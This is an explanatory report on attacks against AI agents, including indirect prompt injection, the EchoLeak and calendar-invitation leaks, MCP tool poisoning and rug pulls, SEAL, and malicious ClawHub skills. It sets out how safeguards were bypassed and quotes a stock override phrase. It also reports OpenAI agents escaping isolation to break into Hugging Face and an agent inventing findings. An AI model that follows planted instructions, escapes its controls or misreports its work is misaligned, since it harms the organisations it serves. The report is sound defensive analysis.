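# Adversarial attacks on AI agents and how organisations update their defences

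## How AI agents work and where attackers can reach them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a goal over several steps by choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent adds a program that acts on some of the model's text, for example by searching a mailbox, querying a database or sending money. Companies use agents for software development, customer support and bookkeeping, and usually connect them to internal systems so that they can finish a task without stopping to ask for help.

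An adversarial attack on an agent is a deliberate attempt to make it act against the interests of the people it works for. The attacker may not need a password or access to the company's network. Agents read emails, web pages, documents and the output of other companies' software, and anyone who can write to one of those sources can try to influence what the agent does.

Tools account for most of the difference between an agent and a chatbot. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes the user of a model without tools as the model's hands, because the model suggests the steps and the person opens the calendar, creates the ticket and sends the email. This is slow, but it lets a person check every action before it happens. An agent removes the delay, but it also removes that check unless the company builds one back in.

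### The agent loop

Nearly all agents run on the same cycle, which engineers call the agent loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets it out for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Stripped of detail, it goes like this:

1. The program assembles the context, meaning all the text and other input that the model sees when it chooses its next step. At the start this holds standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request.
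2. The program sends the context to the model. The model produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool.
3. If the model has requested a tool, the program carries out the call and adds the result to the context.
4. The program sends the longer context back to the model, which chooses again.

The loop ends when the model writes a message for the user instead of requesting another tool call. According to Bolin, a single turn could involve hundreds of tool calls before the user gets an answer.

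The model never accesses the mailbox or the database directly. It writes a request that the surrounding program executes, so a company can check the request before anything happens. This design also means that whatever the model learns along the way enters the same context as its instructions. Codex attaches a role to each message (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority) to indicate how much weight the content should have, but a low-priority passage can still change what the model does next. Blocking that influence entirely would make an agent useless, because it reads a supplier's email so that the contents can affect its next step.

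Every model has a limit on how much context it can take in, so when a Codex conversation grows past a set length, the program replaces it with a summary of what has happened so far. The summary may leave out the text of an outsider's email but keep its gist.

### Tools, skills, memory and credentials

A tool is a function or service that an agent can call, such as email search, a database query or a payment interface. The model receives each tool's name, description and list of accepted inputs, and it chooses among tools largely based on their descriptions. In joint guidance published in May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warned that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

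Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, which the AI developer Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server supplies the tools and their descriptions. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, the shared protocol saves developers from building a separate integration for every tool. In the MCP specification, tools are "model-controlled", which means the model can discover and call them automatically based on its context and the user's prompts. The protocol does not prescribe how users take part, so a company that wants an employee to confirm certain calls has to arrange that itself.

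MCP has spread quickly. Its maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main software kits in their 28 July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated systems download these kits repeatedly, so the figure is a poor guide to how many companies use the protocol. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives a more concrete figure of over 950 MCP servers in the company's own directory.

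Connecting an outside MCP server lets whoever runs it write text into the agent's context. The server's tools may also fall outside the agent's usual protections. Codex runs its own command-line tool inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks the tool can reach, but Bolin points out that the sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits. He also notes that a server can change its list of tools in the middle of a conversation, which he describes as a nuisance for performance. This also affects security, because a company's review of the tools on the day it connected the server does not cover later changes.

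Agents commonly draw on two further stores of text, skills and stored memory. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to perform a particular kind of task, such as reconciling a bank statement. Stored memory consists of notes that an agent keeps from one task and reloads in another, so content an attacker plants today can affect the agent's work next month.

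An agent proves its identity to other systems with credentials such as keys, tokens and accounts, which determine what an attacker gains by steering it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that attackers can steal credentials that organisations leave unchanged, share among several agents or protect poorly. There is some evidence that organisations make these mistakes. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* summarises Arrakis Security's analysis of thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. Nineteen percent of the agents used keys and tokens that never expired and were embedded in their configurations. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days but kept their credentials and connections. Some of them run only monthly or quarterly, and one security vendor's customers may not resemble companies at large,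 so the exact percentages deserve caution. Arrakis's chief executive offers a plausible explanation: in most companies nobody owns the agent, so nobody removes anything when people stop using it.

### An accounts-payable agent

A hypothetical manufacturer uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. A new email in the invoices mailbox starts a run. The program builds the context from the company's instructions (match each invoice to an order, pay only to the bank details on file), the tool descriptions, a skill for reading invoices, notes from memory and the email itself. The model requests the supplier's record and reads it, then queries an outside lookup service, connected through MCP, to check whether the supplier's tax number is valid. If everything matches, the model calls the payment tool, which places a payment in a queue. A finance clerk releases the queued payments each afternoon.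 Before the agent finishes, it stores a note that this supplier bills delivery separately.

Outsiders can supply content at almost every one of these steps.

| Point in the run | What enters the context | Who outside the company can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| An email starts the run | Sender's name, subject and message | Anyone who has the invoices address |
| The agent opens the invoice | Text and images in the attachment | The supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier's mailbox |
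| The agent looks up the supplier | Names, addresses and remarks in the record | Any supplier that enters its own details through a web portal |
| The agent checks the tax number | The lookup service's answer | The service's operator, and whoever supplies its data |
| The model chooses a tool | Tool names and descriptions | The operator of any MCP server that the company does not run |
| The agent loads a skill | Instructions, sometimes code | The skill's author, if the company obtained it from outside |
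| The agent reloads its notes | Text from earlier runs | Nobody directly, though a note may repeat what an outsider wrote |

The mailbox is the simplest way in, since the attacker only has to send one email. The supplier record is easier to overlook because it sits in the company's own database and looks like internal data, even though suppliers wrote part of it. The agent's notes also look internal, but the agent bases them on material that others wrote.

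An email can also start the agent, and other agents have triggers that are even less restricted. In the Arrakis data, 22.9% of agents had at least one unsecured trigger, in some cases a web address that anyone who knew it could use to start the agent.

Employees can also attack an agent directly, by asking it to do something harmful. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, a malicious insider tells a software-update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent's permissions allow both actions, so it carries them out.

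### Threat, vulnerability, risk and control

Security teams use four words for the different parts of such a problem, and everyday speech runs them together.

A threat is a person or event that could cause harm. For the accounts-payable agent, one threat is a fraudster who wants the company to pay a supplier's next invoice into the fraudster's account. A vulnerability is a weakness that the threat can exploit. The agent is vulnerable because it reads a stranger's email in the same context as the company's instructions, so an email announcing new bank details may influence the payment it prepares. Risk combines the likelihood that a threat exploits a vulnerability with the damage that would result. In this example, the company would lose the value of the invoice and still owe the supplier. A control is a safeguard that lowers the likelihood or the damage. The company might require an employee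 to call the supplier on a number already on file before anyone changes the bank details.

When a researcher demonstrates a new attack on agents, this establishes a vulnerability, but the risk to a particular company depends on what its agent can do. An agent that only drafts replies to suppliers may share the weakness with the accounts-payable agent and carry far less risk. Controls also reduce the risk without removing the vulnerability. If the payment tool refuses any amount above €10,000, the fraudster's email is just as persuasive to the agent, but the company loses less.

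We therefore have to ask what each control can detect. Since the July 2026 version of MCP, remote tool calls carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway (a checkpoint for network traffic) can allow or refuse a call without reading the rest of the message. Such a gateway can keep the accounts-payable agent away from the payroll system. But if it reads only the name, it cannot tell a payment to the right account from a payment to the wrong one, because both calls name the same tool. The clerk who releases the queue has a similar problem if the screen shows only the agent's summary of each payment, because an attacker who has influenced the payment may well have influenced the summary too.

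The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. Read literally, this advice rules out an agent that prepares payments. They illustrate the risk with a scenario in which an organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and can then approve payments with the agent's permissions.

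### Attacks on agents and two neighbouring problems

This report covers attacks in which an outsider or a disloyal employee turns an AI agent against the organisation that runs it. News coverage tends to group these attacks with two other problems involving AI agents and hacking.

Criminals and spies also use agents to attack others. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known early case. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations. It called the group GTG-1002 and judged it to be sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. These figures are based on what Anthropic could see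 of its own service, and it added that the agent often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. Organisations can be targets of such attacks even if they run no agents themselves, so they need ordinary network security, and the AI provider needs to detect customers who use its service for espionage.

An agent can also exceed its scope with no attacker involved. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, agents got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". The research institute METR found that roughly 700 agents took part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI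 had been running the models under reduced safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence about how often a company's invoice agent will do anything similar. It does show how easily people confuse this kind of failure with an attack. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI acknowledges that it first understood the episode mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models resorting to unacceptable strategies on hard tasks.

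The same problem could arise with the accounts-payable agent. If it pays the wrong account, the payment log will show a valid request from a trusted agent whether a fraudster planted the new bank details or the model misread an old invoice. An investigator can tell which happened only if the company kept a record of what the agent had read before it acted.

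## Instructions hidden in the material an agent reads

In prompt injection, an attacker puts text into a model's context so that the model does what the attacker wants instead of what its users asked for. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text in, as a customer might with a shop's support agent. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material such as an email, a web page or a job application, which the agent reads while working for someone else. The attacker doesn't need an account to use the agent and may never exchange a message with it.

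The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says he coined the term "prompt injection" for the mixing of trusted and untrusted content in one context. Many people now also apply it to jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model out of its own safety rules. Willison objects because developers who confuse the two tend to ignore prompt injection. They assume the AI company has to deal with a chatbot that a user coaxes into saying something embarrassing. But if an agent forwards a company's email to a stranger, that is a problem for that company and for whoever built the agent.

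### The origin of indirect injection

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described prompt injection by someone other than the user, whereas early research had assumed that the user was the attacker. Developers had begun to connect models to search engines and mailboxes, so anyone who could publish a web page or send an email could supply text to someone else's model. The researchers named this attack indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which then ran on GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the page open in a user's browser, and text on the page that was invisible to the user could influence it.

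Greshake and colleagues also listed ways to deliver the text, including pages that a search will find, emails that an assistant will process, images, and text that users copy and paste themselves. They warned that an email assistant might read a malicious message, look up private data and send that data out. The products they tested have since changed a great deal, so their demonstrations are poor evidence about current agents. Their explanation of the problem, that retrieving outside text blurs the line between data and instructions, is still the usual one.

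### Why outside text can change what an agent does

The argument rests on four premises:

1. The agent's instructions and the material it reads enter the same context.
2. The model tells them apart by judgement it learned in training, and no rule in the software enforces the difference.
3. Outsiders can write some of the material.
4. The surrounding program carries out the actions that the model requests.

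If all four are true, an outsider's text can change what the agent does.

The agent loop creates the shared context. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 78 papers on prompt injection attacks and defences in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*. They contrast agents with ordinary programs, which receive different inputs through separate channels.

Roles like those in Codex inform the model's learned judgement but do not enforce it. An operating system, by contrast, blocks a user who lacks permission from opening a file, however persuasive the request.

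Companies have more control over the last two premises, because they can limit which outsiders' material an agent reads and which actions the program will carry out.

The conclusion is only that outside text *can* change the agent's actions. Models can respond differently to the same input, so a malicious email that fails once may work on another attempt.

Teaching the model to ignore every instruction from outside would also not be enough. Wang and colleagues point to tasks in which the agent is supposed to choose its next action based on what it reads. For example, the manufacturer might tell its agent to hold any invoice whose email mentions a disputed delivery. In such tasks, an attacker can influence the agent's action with a false statement, such as "Our bank details have changed", instead of an instruction. According to Wang and colleagues, existing tests mostly leave out these tasks,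 which makes defences that work by ignoring what the agent reads look better than they are.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases that security teams have known about for nearly 30 years. If a website pastes a visitor's search text directly into a command written in SQL, a language for controlling databases, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and the database will run it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text as a search term whatever it contains.

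Prompt injection and SQL injection both pass off data as instructions, but in December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that comparing them is dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that the comparison leads experienced web developers to expect a similar fix. A database distinguishes commands from values, and a parameterised query enforces that distinction. A language model has no such distinction to enforce, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Judging from how current models work, he concludes there is a strong possibility that prompt injection will never be fully fixed in the way that SQL injection can be.

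David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its authority on the attacker's behalf. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks they should assume a language model will sometimes be confused and ask what the worst outcome would be if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

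He also endorses a simple rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. While the accounts-payable agent reads a stranger's email, it would have only the tools the company would give that stranger. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the agent from preparing payments from emailed invoices, which is its purpose.

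Part of the SQL remedy carries over if the company applies it to the tool instead of the model. The payment tool could accept only a supplier number and an amount, and look up the bank account itself. An email could not then put a new account number into the payment, even if it fooled the model, because ordinary code would enforce a restriction that the model cannot guarantee. The attacker might still influence which supplier gets paid and how much, and the lookup is only as safe as the process for changing supplier records.

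### Can training make the separation reliable enough?

Companies let accounts clerks read email even though clerks, like models, have no enforced boundary between instructions and information. Clerks learn to recognise fraud often enough. Perhaps a model can learn to do the same, in which case the missing boundary would matter less than the NCSC suggests.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) collected instructions aimed at AI systems from public web pages and ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing them. When the models received a page as plain text, they complied in up to 8% of trials, with smaller models complying most often. When the input kept the page's structure, they complied in 0.2% to 1.1% of trials. The models therefore usually treated the planted text as part of the page.

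However, these attacks were mostly crude. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions, and the most common was a command to disregard earlier instructions and return random numbers. An attacker trying to redirect a large payment would take more care and try more than once. If an agent obeys one planted instruction in a hundred, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends a hundred emails has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

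Attackers can automate the search for hidden instructions that an agent will follow. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers they examined used automated search, while tests of defences still relied mainly on handwritten templates. An attacker can test wording on a copy of the agent's model without alerting the target, and wording that works against one company's agent may work against others built on the same model.

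Willison similarly says that catching 95% of attacks, as some commercial products claim to do, is "very much a failing grade" in web security. Google, which trains its own models and sells an assistant that reads people's email, does not claim to stop every attack either. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026), Gavish, of Google's security team, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

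Training reduces the risk, but whether it reduces it enough depends on what the agent's tools allow it to do. One failure in a hundred may be tolerable for an agent that drafts replies for a person to check, but not for one that can send six-figure payments to any account.

### Three conditions that together allow data theft

Willison has a quick test for whether an agent is vulnerable to data theft. He checks whether it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. If it has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction that makes the agent find something confidential and send it to the attacker. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without untrusted content the attacker cannot reach the agent, and without a way to send data out, whatever the agent finds stays inside the company.

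A way to send data out is the easiest condition to miss. Any tool that requests a web address can carry data in the address, and so can an image or a link in the agent's answer. The accounts-payable agent holds suppliers' bank details and reads strangers' email. Its one outside connection is the tax-number lookup, whose operator would see whatever the agent put into a query. If the company later adds a tool for replying to suppliers, everyone who sends an invoice could also receive data from the agent. A reviewer who considered the new tool alone might think it harmless.

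MCP makes such combinations more likely because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources. A single server can also create one. Willison gives the example of the official MCP server for GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. The server could read public issue reports that anyone can file, open private code repositories and publish proposed changes. AI companies usually respond to such attacks by blocking the route through which data leaves their own products, but a company that assembles its own set of tools has to do this itself.

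Willison's test covers only data theft. Attackers can also get an agent to redirect a payment or delete files. These attacks require only that the agent reads untrusted content and has a tool that can do damage, so an agent can pass the test and still be unsafe.

### EchoLeak and the calendar invitation

Researchers have demonstrated this kind of data theft on widely used workplace products. Aim Security found a flaw known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's emails and files. In January 2026, Miggo Security disclosed a flaw in how Google's assistant Gemini handled calendar invitations. The two attacks follow the same sequence.

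| Stage | EchoLeak | Calendar invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Source | An outsider emails an employee | An outsider sends an invitation with instructions in its description |
| Trigger | The employee asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material | The user asks Gemini about their schedule, and Gemini reads the calendar |
| Action | Copilot puts confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer | Gemini writes a summary of private meetings into a new calendar event |
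| Loss | The employee's software loads the image, which sends the details to the attacker | The attacker reads the new event, if the sharing settings allow it |

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an attacker's email got past three safeguards Microsoft already had in place. A classifier screened incoming text for planted instructions, but it passed the email because it read like an ordinary business request. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them. The software loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of the approved Microsoft services would fetch content from elsewhere on request. The attacker also had Copilot leave the email out of its answer, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

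Copilot leaked data through the software that displayed its answers. It could not send email, so a list of its tools would not have revealed this route. A company that reviews an agent therefore has to include the chat window and every service on its approved list. The request that carries the data out may not come from the company's network. In ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT, it came from the provider's systems, where a customer's own monitoring could miss it.

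Researchers usually call EchoLeak a zero-click attack because the employee did not have to open or click on anything the attacker sent. The attack worked only after the employee asked Copilot a question, but Copilot users do that routinely.

Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both made it public in June. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

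EchoLeak stands out among prompt injection attacks because it required so little from the victim and got past several safeguards in a row. Reddy and Gujral describe it as the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system, which seems too strong. Willison lists more than a dozen earlier reports of such weaknesses, going back to April 2023, in products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Slack and others. Like the earlier attacks, EchoLeak was a research demonstration.

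In the calendar case, Gemini wrote the stolen information into the user's own calendar, where the attacker could see it under many companies' sharing settings. A filter on outgoing web traffic would have missed this because the information never had to go to an unfamiliar web address. Requiring Gemini to ask before writing anything would have exposed the attack, since the user had only asked a question and Gemini did not need to create an event to answer it. Google fixed the flaw after Miggo reported it.

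Calendar invitations have worked against other products too. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a controlled test in which researchers used a single invitation to make Comet, Perplexity's AI web browser, reveal a user's saved passwords. Calendars, like email, usually accept entries from strangers, but people tend to think of their calendar as their own data.

### How common the attacks are

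Planted instructions are much easier to count than successful attacks. An attack succeeds only if an agent reads the text, the model complies and no other control stops the action. Most published figures track attacks only as far as one of the early steps.

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for injected instructions. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages in a million. The pages belonged to 285 hosts (roughly, websites) out of nearly 25 million. The researchers call the practice widespread, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers, although their method probably undercounts. They looked for nearly 4,000 known phrases, but a message as ordinary-looking as the EchoLeak email could contain none of them, and the archive doesn't include people's mailboxes.

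Site owners had placed about 81% of the injections themselves. Many wanted to keep AI systems away from their content or to identify automated visitors, and others wanted a flattering description. Most of the injections were not attempts to steal anything. Only 1.8% came from comments and other user contributions, the route an outsider would take to plant text on someone else's site.

Google (2026) also scanned Common Crawl and got many false alarms, often from articles and research papers *about* prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues had the same problem and could confirm only 43% of their matches in the archive. Google found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. But in the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google attributes most of what it saw to individual site owners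 running experiments or pranks. Some pages contained commands to delete all the files on a visitor's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work.

The security company Forcepoint found more worrying examples. According to Check Point Research, Forcepoint confirmed ten cases on live websites, aimed at fraud, data destruction and the theft of access keys. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. However, Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which it took as a sign of organised tooling.

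Check Point's figures come closer to what companies' AI systems receive, because the company monitors prompts for signs of attack. Its detections of long malicious texts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, approaching 1% of observed prompts in May, while detections of short ones stayed roughly level. Check Point Research reasons that long texts are more typical of documents, web pages and tool output, so the rise is consistent with more indirect injection.

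That is a reasonable inference, but length is only a proxy, since a person can paste a long jailbreak into a chatbot and a planted instruction can be one sentence. Check Point also notes that prompts have grown as companies adopt agents, so some of the increase may come from agents reading more material, which gives the detector more to flag. Check Point's promotional page *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* omits this caution and includes the line "Indirect Prompt Injections Rose Fivefold In 3 Months".

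A detection may be a false alarm, or a real attempt that failed because the model ignored it or the product blocked it. Check Point gives no success rate, so readers can't tell from its figures how many companies lost data or money. The figures also leave out attacks that the detector failed to recognise, which may be the ones that matter most.

The best evidence about a particular agent is probably in its own records. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an injection, and he advises organisations to log tool calls and investigate the ones that fail. For the accounts-payable agent, a run of rejected payments after emails from one unknown sender would be more informative than any survey of the web.

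## Attacks through tools, skills and software suppliers

In the accounts-payable example, an outside company runs the service that checks tax numbers. The program loads tool descriptions at the start of each run, so the service's description enters the agent's context before any invoice does. The model has no access to the tool's code and relies on the description to decide when to call the tool.

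A useful tool description has to contain something close to instructions, such as when to use the tool or which other tool the agent should call first. Whoever writes the description can add harmful instructions to the legitimate ones. This is one form of tool poisoning, which places harmful instructions in a tool's description, metadata or output. Poisoned output works like any other indirect prompt injection. A poisoned description has a wider reach because it is in the agent's context on every run, even if the agent never uses the tool.

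The tool's code can therefore be harmless. For example, a lookup service might answer every tax query correctly, but its description might add that large payments must first go to a "verification account". If the model follows that instruction, it will misdirect payments through the company's own payment tool, and a test of the lookup service would find nothing wrong.

In April 2025 Willison discussed a similar example, a tool for adding two numbers that had an unnecessary third input for text. Its description contained an instruction to read a private file and put the contents in that input. The agent used its own permissions to open the file and passed the contents to the tool, whose code never opened the file itself.

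### Four cases that need different controls

Attacks through a supplier take four main forms, which often overlap.

| Case | What the attacker supplies | What does the damage | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned description | Harmful instructions in the tool's text | The agent, using any tool it has | Reading the description before connecting the tool |
| Interference with another tool | Text about another tool, or a copy of its name | The other tool, or a call that goes to the wrong server | Reviewing all the tools together and refusing duplicate names |
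| Change after approval | A harmless tool first, a harmful one later | The new description or the new code | Comparing the tool with the approved version |
| Ordinary malicious code | A program that steals or destroys data | The program itself, once someone runs it | Malware scanning and a sandbox |

Attackers don't always need persuasive text to interfere with an agent. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examined hosts, the programs that run the agent and connect it to MCP servers. The hosts called whatever tool the model named without verifying the choice. If two servers offered tools with the same name, a call could go to the wrong server, whether the name clash was deliberate or accidental.

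### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined three of these cases in one attack. The researchers connected an agent to a trusted MCP server for WhatsApp and to a second server they controlled. The second server offered a tool that returned a random fact of the day, and the user approved the tool.

When the server started a second time, it supplied a different description, a switch researchers often call a "rug pull". The new description contained instructions to change the recipient of WhatsApp messages and include the user's earlier conversations. The next message the agent sent went to the attacker's number and contained the chat history the agent had already loaded. The agent never called the fact tool. Invariant Labs points out that isolating the malicious server's code would not have helped, because the attack relied only on the agent following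 instructions.

Both products the researchers discuss, Cursor and Claude Desktop, ask the user to confirm each tool call. But in the demonstration, the confirmation box showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a one-word greeting. Users had to scroll sideways to see the stolen messages, which were further along the same line. Confirmation would have worked better if the box had shown the recipient's name and the whole message. The products also did not notify users when a tool's description changed, so users had no reason to look closely.

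In a second experiment, the researchers sent the victim a WhatsApp message containing instructions, without using a malicious server. They obtained the victim's contacts, but they had to rework the text and found the attack slightly harder. They suggest this may be because models learn to give tool output less weight than tool descriptions. If so, a tool supplier could attack an agent more easily than a stranger who sends an email. Two demonstrations are weak evidence for that, and Invariant, which sells agent security products, did not report how often either attack failed.

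### How often poisoned descriptions succeed

Larger tests now show more reliably how often these attacks succeed. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran 45 attack scenarios against 18 models in July 2026, using 11 popular frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and OpenAI's plain interface. In each test, a user made an innocent request to an agent connected to one legitimate server and one malicious server, with a planted secret in its files.

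The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the tests that produced a result. Success depended far more on the model than on the framework. Success rates ranged from 0.4% against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% against Amazon Nova Pro, and nine of the twelve configurations fell between 23% and 26%. None of the frameworks inspected tool descriptions for harmful instructions.

Pydantic AI had a lower rate of 16.6% because it does not allow two tools to be registered with the same name. Fourteen of the scenarios copied the name of a legitimate tool, so they failed before anything reached the model. Other frameworks could easily add the same check.

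Of the successful attacks behind the 22.9% figure, only 12.1% verifiably sent the secret to the researchers' collection server. But in about half of the successful attacks, the agent had called one of the malicious server's own tools, which the researchers had built only to record the call. A real attacker's tool would do more, so counting only confirmed thefts would understate the danger.

The low rates for the best models should also be read with caution, because Shaikh and Montaruli based their scenarios on published techniques, which may have been in the models' training data, and did not adjust the attacks to each model. They also found that in four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

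The researchers reported their findings to the maintainers of the MCP software kit and to three companies that make agent frameworks. All four declined to treat the findings as flaws in their own software. LangChain argued that its library should pass on exactly what a server supplies. Microsoft replied that the attacker must already control an MCP server, and that its documentation describes such servers as trusted. Deepset expects users to vet an outside server as they would any other company's API. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the protocol's July 2026 revision moves even more of the enforcement to companies' own endpoints and developers.

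The vendors are right that a company that connects a malicious server has already made a mistake. But a company may trust a server to supply a random fact without trusting it to redirect WhatsApp messages, and connecting the server currently allows both. Deepset's comparison fails for the same reason. An ordinary program that queries an outside service uses the answer in ways its developer chose in advance, whereas an agent may treat the service's text as a reason to use some other tool.

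### SEAL and attacks that last through a task

Most tests of tool poisoning try the attack only once, at a single step. A working agent may take many steps before the situation an attacker planned for arises. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poisoning still works late in a task. The paper calls this "persistence", but the term covers only the rounds of a single task, not the agent's stored memory or later tasks.

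The researchers first tested a simple attack in which a malicious tool posed as a translation utility. Its description included an instruction to use it whenever garbled text appeared. They then planted garbled text at different points in a 20-round task. For most models, the attack soon stopped working as the rounds accumulated. When the researchers inserted a phrase about the garbled text into the reasoning of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, the model went from ignoring the malicious tool to calling it about 90% of the time. They concluded that a longer context had made the model less likely to mention the garbled text in its reasoning, and so less likely to act on it.

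SEAL is the researchers' automated method for finding text that prompts the model to bring up the condition by itself. They tested it in seven scenarios lasting 6 to 10 rounds, with the condition appearing at every possible round after the first. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the version that plants text in an outside source succeeded in 75% of trials, compared with about 8% for the plain attack.

SEAL had a smaller advantage on a second small model, Llama-3.1-8B, where it succeeded in about 90% of trials compared with about 73% for the plain attack. Whether ordinary tool poisoning fades over a long task therefore depends heavily on the model. Zhou and colleagues also report relatively high success when they reused the attack text on larger models, including GPT-5.5, without optimising it again.

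The researchers' agents had only two or three tools to choose from, which made them more likely to select a malicious one. Text optimised for three tools never worked when the researchers used it unchanged on an agent with 20. After they optimised it for 20 tools, it succeeded in two-thirds of trials, though in just one scenario. An attacker therefore needs a good guess at the target's tools, which is often possible because many MCP servers are public.

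The attack also requires the company to connect the malicious tool, and reviewing tools first may not prevent this. The researchers had GPT-4o inspect tool descriptions before use. It caught all five kinds of crude injection and raised no false alarms, but it missed every SEAL description, probably because they read like ordinary advice on handling errors.

### Malicious skills in the OpenClaw ecosystem

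Attacks through skills are no longer limited to demonstrations. OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent, became popular in early 2026 along with ClawHub, a public registry where anyone can upload a skill. *VeriGrey* (2026) notes that the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub lets agents find and add further skills by themselves. An agent with that skill can acquire new software without the company's approval.

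In late January 2026 Koi Security began auditing ClawHub and found a coordinated campaign, now known as ClawHavoc. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February investigators had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The skills installed programs that stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. To publish a skill, the attackers needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. They chose names similar to those of popular skills and inflated their download counts and ratings.

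Most of these attacks were familiar malware distributed in a new way. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub repositories and found that 86.3% used the same method: the skill offered to do something useful but required the user or the agent to first install another program, which was the malware. The sample reflects a few large campaigns, so it is better evidence of what attackers have done than of what they could do. It also includes two skills that redefined the agent's identity, which would be pointless in an ordinary software package.

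Estimates of the share of malicious skills in a registry depend on who counts and how. Snyk, a security company, scanned 3,984 skills and confirmed malicious payloads in 76, or about 2%. It found at least one critical security issue in 13.4%, a broader category that includes skills not meant to be harmful. At least eight of the confirmed malicious skills were still available on ClawHub when Snyk's *Technical Report* (2026) came out.

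A harmful skill can also be difficult to trace afterwards. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) summarises a comparison of MCP tools and skills by Noma Security, another vendor. When an agent calls an MCP tool, a company can log the request and the response. When an agent loads a skill, the log records that it loaded, but tracing a later file deletion to one sentence in the skill is largely guesswork.

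### What Ox Security found in 542,207 components

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Ox Security searched 542,207 open-source components for suspicious ones between July and October 2026. It compared MCP servers and agent skills with older kinds of software, namely packages from the main public registries for JavaScript and Python (npm and PyPI).

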